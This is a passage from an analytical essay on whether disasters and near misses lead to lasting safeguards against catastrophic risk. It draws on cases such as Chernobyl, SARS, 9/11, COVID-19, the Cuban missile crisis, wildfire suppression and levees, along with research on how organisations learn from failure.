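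Rules on how to run reactors took longer and were weaker. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996, ten years after the Chernobyl accident, and relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter design requirements, but other governments would accept only a non-binding declaration.

All these agreements are still in force, and they also cover some accidents that don't involve reactors. In 1987 Brazil got foreign help under the assistance convention after scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. But reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

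Chernobyl may also have influenced nuclear disarmament, though at most it strengthened a view Mikhail Gorbachev already held. He had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the explosion. He later wrote that the accident had opened his eyes to the consequences of nuclear war, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States eliminating a whole class of missiles. If the accident helped bring about the treaty, it would be an important case of a disaster leading to safeguards against a different risk.

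### SARS and the International Health Regulations

SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. It killed 774 people before governments contained it in July 2003. China had concealed the outbreak for months. The International Health Regulations then in force didn't require it to report a new disease, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

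In May 2005, less than two years after SARS was contained, the World Health Assembly adopted new regulations. They required governments to report any potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and allowed the World Health Organization (WHO) to act on information from other sources. As after Chernobyl, much of the work had been done before the disaster. The Assembly had asked for a revision in 1995, but it had led to little change. SARS therefore sped up and strengthened a reform that was already under way.

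The regulations have lasted, but countries have been worse at keeping the promises that cost more money. They were supposed to have adequate laboratories, surveillance and trained staff by 2012, but only about a fifth said they did. The duty to report outbreaks also worked badly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2019 local officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who warned of a new disease, and WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources.

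Taiwan's experience with SARS is one of the best national examples of a disaster leaving a country better prepared for a later one. Taiwan set up a permanent epidemic command centre in 2004 and was inspecting passengers from Wuhan on the last day of 2019. It had seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while the United States, with 14 times as many people, had over 350,000.

Countries that had suffered from SARS did not always handle COVID-19 better. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS, and only 25 people died of COVID-19 there in 2020. Canada lost 44 people to SARS and created a national public health agency in response, but over 15,000 Canadians died of COVID-19 in 2020. The agency's early-warning network, which had picked up signs of SARS in China, had stopped issuing alerts in 2019. Taiwan is an island that closed its borders early, which may explain as much of its success as the memory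 of SARS does, though that memory probably made Taiwan quicker to close them.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, and Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks. It could act that quickly partly because officials had wanted many of the act's surveillance powers for years. The political opening after a disaster helps whatever proposal is ready, whether or not it is a good response to the disaster.

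One well-aimed response to the September 11 attacks was to require airlines, from April 2003, to have cockpit doors that an attacker couldn't break down. At a modest cost, this removed the weakness the hijackers had exploited. But in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the locked door to keep the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

Other parts of the response addressed the wrong danger. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, although the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Iraq had collaborated in the attacks. The invasion also divided the United States from France, Germany and Russia. Ordinary people overreacted too, by driving instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 more American road deaths in the year after the attacks.

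The government also moved its disaster relief agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. By 2005, nearly three-quarters of the department's grants to emergency services went to programmes focused on terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that year, the federal response was slow and disorganised. The agency had other problems, so we can't attribute the failure to the reorganisation alone. But reacting to one danger can plausibly leave a country less prepared for another. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* examines whether the bureaucratic changes after 11 September meaningfully changed policy, a harder test than whether a new department exists.

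### What did governments do after COVID-19?

WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, far more than the other three disasters combined. It didn't produce the strongest safeguards, partly because it isn't a typical focusing event. It lasted for years and harmed almost everyone, so politicians were dealing with an emergency while others asked them to prepare for the next one. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* also describes widespread misinformation and political polarisation around the pandemic. People who disagreed about what had gone wrong wanted different reforms.

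Ord's disappointment with preparedness budgets is still justified. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress never funded most of it. WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help fill that gap, and early pledges came to about $2 billion, less than a fifth of one year's need. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, even though the technology had produced some of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

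In October 2026 the UN General Assembly acknowledged in a non-binding declaration that the world was still underprepared, allAfrica reported.

**Research on dangerous pathogens.** The United States has acted more forcefully on gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or more transmissible, often to predict how it might evolve. In July 2026 the government announced that it would no longer fund "dangerous" work of this kind, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It planned to implement the policy in mid-November.

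Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new policy could apply to any biological agent if the research risks certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), an independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban, and offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't yet cover most privately funded research.

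The government was responding to a suspected cause, since the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. That doesn't make the policy wrong, because a laboratory could start a later pandemic even if none started this one. The more serious objection is that the policy might stop useful work. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could be too strict or too loose. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

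WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency. They left the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens, for later. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would make some of the resulting vaccines and treatments available through WHO. The target is 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated.

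No country can sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) is finished. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and in November WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. After that, 60 countries would have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

The dispute is mostly about which side has to trust the other. In *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Cullinan (2026) reports that African countries want benefit-sharing to have equal standing with access to pathogens. They have proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before getting access. Some negotiators think manufacturers could get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan answered that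 countries will share quickly and confidently only "when they can see what comes back".

COVID-19 gave poorer countries good reasons for this distrust. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, and when South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in 2021, many governments banned flights from the region. The pandemic therefore created much of the demand for a treaty, but also much of the distrust that is delaying it.

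**Withdrawal from cooperation.** The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026. President Trump's order cited WHO's handling of COVID-19 as a reason. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* recounts real mistakes by WHO, which at one point advised people against wearing masks and didn't officially accept until 2024 that the virus was airborne. But leaving doesn't fix those mistakes, and American officials admitted they had not yet replaced the foreign data that could give early warning of a new pandemic.

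The United States had been paying WHO about $680 million a year on average. Lin (2026), in the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that WHO cut its two-year budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. China promised $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no record of any payment. In the General Assembly, 153 countries voted for the pandemic declaration, and the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, according to allAfrica (2026). Governments had hoped to adopt it without a vote.

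**Reaction against public health measures.** By September 2021, at least 26 US states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Some of these laws limited how long an emergency order could last without the legislature's consent, which is a defensible check on officials. Others prevented schools or local authorities from requiring masks or quarantine, whatever the disease. The share of American children starting school with both measles vaccinations also fell, from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, below the 95% usually thought necessary to prevent outbreaks.

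COVID-19 has so far mostly failed as a warning to governments. By 2026 the United States had left WHO, and many American officials had less power to respond to an outbreak than in 2019. The pandemic did bring some narrower successes. Scientists learned to produce vaccines faster, WHO's members strengthened the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the Pandemic Agreement would not exist without the pandemic. It is too early for a final verdict, since the Convention on Nuclear Safety took ten years.

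The effect on existential risk is harder to judge, because it depends mainly on engineered pandemics. Ord estimates that risk at one in 30 for the century, so a 5% relative change would be about 0.17 percentage points. The research policy could plausibly reduce the risk by that much, and weaker cooperation could plausibly raise it by as much, but no one has measured either effect.

### Do warnings carry over to other risks?

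Beckstead expected people to guard mainly against the kind of danger they had just experienced. These four disasters mostly fit this expectation.

| Disaster | Main safeguard | Time until adoption | Did it last? | Reach beyond the same kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on reporting and assistance | 5 months | Yes | Other radiation accidents |
| SARS, 2003 | International Health Regulations | About 2 years | Yes, but many countries never met the requirements | Chemical and radiation emergencies, though so far mainly on paper |
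| 11 September 2001 | Aviation security and a new department | Weeks to 14 months | Yes | Possibly harmful for hurricanes |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | Not yet in force | None so far |

The International Health Regulations are the clearest example of a broad safeguard, since they cover any serious health emergency, including a chemical or radiation accident. In practice, all eight international emergencies that WHO declared from 2009 to 2024 involved infectious diseases.

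American biodefence is a better example of carry-over. In the weeks after the 11 September attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The government then spent billions of dollars on vaccines and drugs against biological attack, including a safer smallpox vaccine. Nobody has attacked with smallpox, but in 2022 the vaccine became the main protection against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease. The agency that grew out of this effort also helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines. Fear of terrorism therefore improved preparation for natural disease. However, about 20 million doses of the smallpox vaccine had expired by the start of the mpox outbreak, and the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses.

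The same spending may have created new dangers. More laboratories began to work with deadly pathogens, and in 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking their number. According to the FBI, the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

The American research policy of 2026 also bars funding for mirror life, as Huxiu notes, and this is its most interesting provision for existential risk. Mirror life means engineered microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural organisms. Nobody has made one, but in theory such microbes could threaten all life on Earth. Worry about COVID-19's origin therefore helped produce a policy that also covers a quite different and possibly much larger danger. Prominent scientists had published a warning about mirror life in December 2024, so the proposal was already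 available when there was an opportunity to change policy. Still, the safeguards extended only from one kind of biological research to another.

In all of these cases, equipment, organisations or legal powers carried over because they happened to be useful for something else, not because public alarm about one danger had turned into general concern about catastrophe. The effect of a warning therefore depends partly on how broadly officials write the response. For example, a duty to report "any health emergency" can help with a danger nobody has thought of, unlike a duty to report three listed diseases.

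### The disasters and reforms that people forget

These examples could easily make disasters seem to lead to safeguards more often than they do, because people remember a disaster partly for the reform that followed it. For example, if 20 of 100 disasters lead to a serious safeguard, and people later remember 90% of those disasters but only 30% of the rest, they will remember 18 disasters with a safeguard and 24 without one. Disasters will seem to lead to safeguards 43% of the time, rather than 20%.

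Birkland's *After Disaster* partly avoids this problem by starting with types of disaster instead of famous reforms. The four cases here don't avoid it, because they are among the best-known disasters of the past 40 years. They can show how a safeguard comes about, but not how often disasters lead to one.

People sometimes adopt safeguards without a disaster to prompt them. In 1974, soon after scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. Scientists discussed precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research, before any known accident had harmed anyone.

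The guidelines have lasted half a century. They became less strict as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared, and in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits the original guidelines with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research. We can't tell how many accidents they prevented, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous. But they show that foresight can sometimes produce lasting safeguards without a disaster, at least when a small group of experts is worried and one agency pays for most of the research.

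If a reform would have come ten years later without a catastrophe, we should credit the catastrophe with ten years of protection. The revision of the health regulations had already been on the agenda for eight years when SARS arrived, so SARS may mainly have sped up a reform that would have happened anyway.

### Conditions that recur

The fastest reforms, including the nuclear conventions, the oil-spill law and the Patriot Act, used proposals that already existed. The Patriot Act also illustrates that speed is poor evidence of quality. People who expect a warning event can therefore prepare by writing good proposals and getting experts to agree on them.

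A disaster is also more likely to lead to lasting safeguards if governments agree on what went wrong. It was clear that the Soviet Union had kept quiet about Chernobyl and that China had concealed SARS, so requiring countries to report such events was the obvious remedy. After COVID-19, governments and citizens disagreed about what had gone wrong, and blamed laboratories, WHO, lockdowns or the greed of rich countries, depending on their politics.

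Cheap safeguards are more likely to last than expensive ones. Promising to report an accident costs almost nothing until one happens, whereas a laboratory or a vaccine stockpile needs money every year, and most years pass without an emergency. A permanent organisation can help protect that money, but its own funding also needs protection, as WHO's budget shows.

Finally, the disaster has to leave governments able and willing to cooperate. SARS and Chernobyl were frightening, but neither did much damage to the governments responding to them. COVID-19 was far deadlier, and the response to it has been slower and more divided. With so few cases, we can't conclude that larger disasters produce worse safeguards, and the founding of the United Nations after World War II is an important counterexample. Still, a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would draw ample attention to the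 need for reform, but make it much harder for governments to agree on its causes, pay for prevention and trust each other.

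## Do people learn as much from near misses as from disasters?

A near miss can reveal a danger without killing anyone or weakening the governments that must respond. If people learned as much from near misses as from disasters, humanity could get most of the protective effect of a catastrophe without suffering one. In *Lessons learned in blood* (2023), Catherine Tinsley, who studies how managers judge risk, writes that near misses precede most man-made disasters, so people should have many chances to learn.

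What people should conclude from a near miss depends on how much they know about it. Suppose a safety system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one has a 1% chance of disaster each year and a 2% chance of a near miss, while for a weak one the chances are 10% and 30%. The overall chance of disaster is then 5.5% a year. Someone who knows only that a year passed without a disaster should lower this estimate slightly, to 5.3%, but someone who also knows there was a near miss should raise it to 9.4%.

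### Failed rockets and mine accidents

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested whether organisations that launch rockets learn more from failure or from success. They studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. They estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

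Past launch failures reduced the chance of later ones much more than past successes did. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If these rates stayed constant, they would keep 70% and 4% respectively after three years. "Learning" here means the estimated effect of past experience on later launches, since the researchers couldn't observe knowledge directly.

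The size of a failure mattered too, and organisations learned little from small failures and near misses. In October 2002, insulating foam came off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. Three months later, foam came off during the launch of Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports Desai's explanation that NASA considered the first flight a success and the second a failure.

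New rockets tend to fail on their early flights and become more reliable as engineers gain practice. Some of this improvement could look like learning from failure in the rocket study, unless its model fully separates the effect of failure from the effect of practice. People also don't always learn more from failure. Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) followed heart surgeons who were learning a new procedure, and found that they learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. People may find it easier to blame bad luck when the failure is their own.

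Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety* gives these estimates:

| Event | Mines that became safer | Fall in the risk of a fatal accident | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | The same mine | About 85% | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
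| Minor accident | The same mine | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident | All US mines | 2.5–3% | Strongest after three or four years, then fading |

The average mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so cutting its risk by 85% for a year prevents only about 0.003 accidents. The whole industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so reducing that by 2.5–3% would prevent about one. If both estimates are right, nearly all the benefit of a mine disaster goes to mines that didn't have one. But the industry-wide effect is harder to establish, because mining was becoming safer for other reasons. Some of the 85% reduction may also come from mines closing after an accident rather than from learning.

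Madsen was surprised that mines forgot so quickly. He suggested staff turnover was partly responsible, as 37% of mine workers left their jobs each year. If all workers were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those who had experienced an accident would still be at the mine five years later. This fits the timing of the forgetting well, although his data couldn't show why mines learned or forgot.

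### Why a lucky escape can make people bolder

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, avoided failure only by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

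Their later experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to keep driving when forecasters expected a sandstorm. Everyone knew a storm carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group kept driving, compared with 13% of the others.

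People don't seem to have grown bolder after a near miss by revising the odds. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering it could have been reasonable. If the risk really was 40% per storm, the rover had only a 22% chance of surviving three, so a driver who heard that it had survived them might well suspect that the true risk was lower.

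A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. If trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude that the house is well protected or that only luck saved it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested both interpretations with decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took fewer precautions against the next hazard when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

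The researchers call the first interpretation a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by an association of workplace health specialists, notes that people with a vulnerable near miss in mind take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. This suggests that the vulnerable interpretation mostly prevents complacency and may not make people especially careful.

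People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale developed with 298 online respondents, whose scores predicted how they would respond to a hypothetical near miss. This suggests that a country's response to a near miss could depend on who is in charge.

Most of these studies used hypothetical choices, and real near misses don't always make people careless. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research on South Carolina, where many people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 before it struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached two months later, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on whether people left.

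### Airlines and the dangers they already recognise

The airline industry probably pays more attention to near misses than any other industry. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether each airline's safety improved after accidents and near misses. Airlines learned from their own accidents and from those of other airlines, but they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

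Airlines take near misses such as fires on board and ice on the wings seriously because both have caused accidents before, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). But airlines didn't improve after events that seemed harmless. The Enterprise's *Airlines don’t learn enough from near-miss incidents* lists faulty cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down after landing, and false alarms among these events.

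A risky practice can come to seem normal if nothing goes wrong for long enough. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* recounts the crash of Southwest Flight 1455 in March 2000. The pilots made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk" to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane went through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The same kind of approach had worked before, and investigators thought it probably would have worked this time on a longer runway.

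Even a familiar danger, such as a midair collision, can go uncorrected if nobody takes responsibility for it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, from ThinkReliability, a company that sells accident analysis, describes years of near misses there. The National Transportation Safety Board counted 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner came within about 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The regulator restricted the helicopter route only after the crash.

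Organisations can make themselves take near misses more seriously. Design World reports a study of NASA, co-authored by Madsen, in which staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. A fixed rule may be more dependable than a leader's emphasis, because it applies even when managers feel reassured. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* explains that in American nuclear power, a "near miss" is an event that raises the risk of reactor damage enough for the regulator to send inspectors.

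### Learning and forgetting

Organisations that learn from a serious failure can still return to their old habits. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed a theory of this cycle from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons.

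After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on clinical trials. The researchers took this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. Over time the effect wore off and other priorities returned. The researchers think this led to later errors. None of the companies managed to focus equally on innovation and safety.

The study offers several reasons for the forgetting, including staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without errors. The last is the most troubling, because successful precautions produce such periods. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that outside pressure weakens as the media and the public lose interest.

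Patents and articles measure what a company pays attention to, not how safe its drugs are. Drugs also take many years to develop, so an error in 2003 could result from a decision made before the company's previous error. The evidence that attention shifts after an error is therefore stronger than the evidence that forgetting causes the next error.

NASA's history shows a much slower cycle. In *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, Jones describes how the agency paid far more attention to safety after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, but was neglecting it again by the time Challenger exploded in 1986. NASA then adopted better methods of calculating risk. Later, under its "faster, better, cheaper" policy, it dismantled much of its traditional reliability engineering, and Columbia was lost in 2003. The three disasters were 19 and 17 years apart, long enough for many people who remembered one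 to have left NASA before the next.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the nuclear false alarms

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is perhaps the best example of governments learning from a near miss. During the crisis, a long message from Khrushchev offering a settlement took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline between them, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

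Both measures had been under discussion before the crisis. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, partly because people worried about radioactive fallout, and the United States had proposed faster communication between leaders in April 1962. The crisis therefore probably sped up these agreements rather than inspiring them. They were also modest. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to sign it.

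In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that the military had learned much less from other near misses during the same crisis. In one, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the launch signal instead of the intruder alarm, and nuclear-armed fighter planes headed for the runway until an officer drove out to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because a test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

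Another false alarm came seventeen years later, in November 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and seemed to show a massive Soviet attack. NORAD then built a separate facility for testing, which fixed that specific problem, but its warning system could still fail in other ways. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings, and some bomber crews started their engines.

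Sagan argued that military organisations have strong reasons not to learn from near misses. Officers who report a mistake may damage their careers, secrecy keeps the details from people who could use them, and the causes are often so unclear that units can blame each other. Officials can also present a false alarm as a success. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart investigated the alarms and concluded in 1980 that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the warnings as false.

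The senators' conclusion is partly right, because human checks did prevent a disaster each time. But the repeated false alarms also show that the system relied on those checks, and that they might fail during a real crisis, when officers would expect an attack. The absence of any accidental nuclear war is only weak evidence that the whole system is safe, just as a year without disaster hardly changes the estimate in the opening example.

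The missile crisis probably led to agreements because Kennedy and Khrushchev had experienced the danger themselves. The crisis lasted 13 days, and both men knew they might have lost control of it. Nobody could hide it from the public or blame it on a faulty chip. The two leaders also had the authority to act on what they had learned, and a hotline cost very little. The false alarms, by contrast, were over within minutes, and most of the people who knew about them worked for the organisations that had made the mistakes.

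Some people drew the wrong lesson even from the Cuban missile crisis. Cyrus Vance, President Johnson's deputy defence secretary, later said officials had expected gradual military pressure to work in Vietnam because it had seemed to work in Cuba. The Soviet Union also expanded its arsenal, from a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory in 1962 to over 1,000 by the end of the decade. It had already planned some of that expansion, but humiliation over Cuba probably strengthened the case for it. The crisis may therefore have made an accidental war less likely while making any war that did happen more destructive.

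### What firms can and cannot show about states

The research on firms makes it more plausible that governments will overlook a harmless near miss when the danger is unfamiliar. That tendency appeared in experiments with individuals and in airline records, so it probably affects officials too. *The more severe the merrier* (Keith, Horvath and Klamar, 2020) also found that people learn more from errors at work when the consequences are severe. If the same is true of governments, a catastrophe would be a stronger warning than a near miss.

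But we can't infer much from the size of the effect in firms about how much a catastrophe would reduce later risk. Regulators and courts still function after a fatal accident at a coal mine, but they might not after a global catastrophe. Much of the improvement at other mines probably came from stricter regulation, and no regulator can force a nuclear-armed state to change its procedures.

Mining companies also mostly agree on what they want to prevent, while rival states may use a crisis to learn how to win the next one. This makes near misses between states harder to learn from than accidents within a single organisation, unless both sides see the danger as shared.

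States do have one advantage, because a treaty can outlast the people who remember why they needed it. Kennedy died in 1963 and Khrushchev lost power in 1964, but their successors used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and the test ban is still in force. Nobody can measure how much either has reduced the risk of nuclear war, but even a small reduction can be valuable if it lasts. If a safeguard cut a constant yearly risk by 5% for 60 years, it would prevent about as much harm as an 85% cut that lasted two years and then faded over the next three.

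## Does preventing small accidents make large ones worse?

If organisations learn mainly from accidents that cause harm, preventing those accidents could leave them unaware of their weaknesses. Some writers claim that preventing small accidents even makes the eventual large one more likely or more severe. If that were true of catastrophes in general, avoiding smaller ones for a long time would increase the danger from a larger one.

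The claim that preventing small accidents makes large ones worse often confuses three responses to small accidents. Suppose a corroded pipe at a chemical plant leaks a little. Replacing the pipe prevents further small leaks and removes the cause of a large one. Leaving the leaks out of the records prevents nothing and stops anyone else from learning about the pipe. Wrapping the pipe in tape stops the leaks, but the corrosion continues, and after a few quiet years the company raises the pressure. The absence of small accidents allows the hazard to build up only in this third case.

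### Wildfires

The best physical example of build-up is wildfire. In many dry forests, frequent small fires used to burn off dead needles and branches. When crews put these fires out, the fuel stays on the ground and a later fire burns hotter. Fire researchers call this the suppression paradox.

In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024), Kreider, Higuera and colleagues distinguished the paradox from a second effect, which they named the suppression bias. Crews can easily put out mild fires but can do almost nothing about extreme ones, so the fires that escape are mostly severe. People fight fires nearly everywhere, so the researchers couldn't measure the size of this bias in real forests. Instead, they simulated fires with identical weather, fuel and terrain, and varied only how hard crews fought them.

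Under the heaviest suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than double the share without suppression. Average severity rose by about as much as a century of climate change would raise it. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression.

However, this doesn't mean that suppression made any particular fire worse. Suppose there would have been 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones, and crews put out 80 mild fires and one severe one. The proportion of severe fires rises from 10% to 47%, although there is one fewer. Someone worried about the worst fires should care about the number of severe fires, not their average severity. In the simulation, heavy suppression also reduced the total area burned.

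The paradox is a better reason for worry, but the simulation leaves most of it out because earlier fires don't affect later ones. The researchers did vary the amount of fuel separately. At the rate they estimated for the western United States, fuel would have to build up for about 102 years to raise average severity as much as the bias did. As fuel increased, burned area doubled every 19 years under heavy suppression and every 94 years without it, though it started much smaller under heavy suppression.

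Build-up also depends on the vegetation. In 1999, Jon Keeley and colleagues examined fire records for California's shrublands and found that fires had not become larger since 1910, despite decades of firefighting. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) simulated fires in Mediterranean landscapes. In the simulation, strong suppression cut the area burned by up to 89% and also reduced large fires' share of that area, which was 82–85% without suppression.

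Even where fuel does build up, foresters have better options than waiting for accidents. They can burn the undergrowth deliberately in mild weather, or fight intense fires harder than mild ones. In a simulation by Kreider and colleagues, the second policy reduced the share burned at high severity by about a sixth compared with no suppression, though they accept that it won't always be safe or practical, especially near houses.

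### Levees

Flood protection can lead to a different kind of build-up, in which more people live in the path of a river that is no more dangerous than before. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build more houses behind it, and a flood large enough to overtop it then destroys more. The geographer Gilbert White warned about this in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the levee effect.

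A hypothetical town of 1,000 houses has a 10% chance each year of a flood that destroys 100 of them and a 0.5% chance of one that destroys them all. On average, it loses 15 houses a year. A levee that stops only the smaller flood reduces this to five. If the town then grows to 3,000 houses, the average returns to 15 and the worst flood destroys three times as many houses as before. The levee has still allowed 2,000 more families to live there, and some of them might otherwise have built on another flood plain.

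New Orleans is a real example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government began building a large new levee system. The planning researcher Raymond Burby found that officials had justified it mainly by the new development it would allow, which made up 79% of the expected benefits. In 2005 the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina, and about 80% of the city flooded.

A town can avoid much of the levee effect by restricting construction or requiring raised houses. This is politically difficult after decades without a flood, when landowners want to build and few residents remember the last one.

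In ordinary policy, a safeguard that reduces average losses is usually worth having even if it makes rare disasters somewhat larger. But for existential risk, the largest events are almost all that matter. A safeguard could save many lives on average and still raise existential risk if it made people dependent on something that might fail everywhere at once.

### Does the argument work for politics?

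In *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), the essayist Nassim Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth extended this reasoning to politics. They argued that suppressing a system's ordinary ups and downs makes it look calm while it becomes more fragile. Their main example was the Arab uprisings of 2011. Egypt's government had seemed stable for decades, and the United States had supported it partly for that reason, but the uprising there brought it down within weeks. They made a similar argument about the financial crisis of 2008, which happened after policymakers had spent years trying to smooth out smaller downturns.

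The financial example resembles a levee, because banks that expect a calm economy or a rescue can borrow more. The political example is less convincing as a case of build-up, because a small riot can create more anger, especially if the police kill someone, whereas a small fire consumes fuel. Small upheavals also spread. The uprising in Tunisia, for example, encouraged the one in Egypt. Small wars don't seem to use up hostility either, since Barceló found that victims of wartime violence were consistently more hostile to their former enemies. The Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 probably made the First World War more likely.

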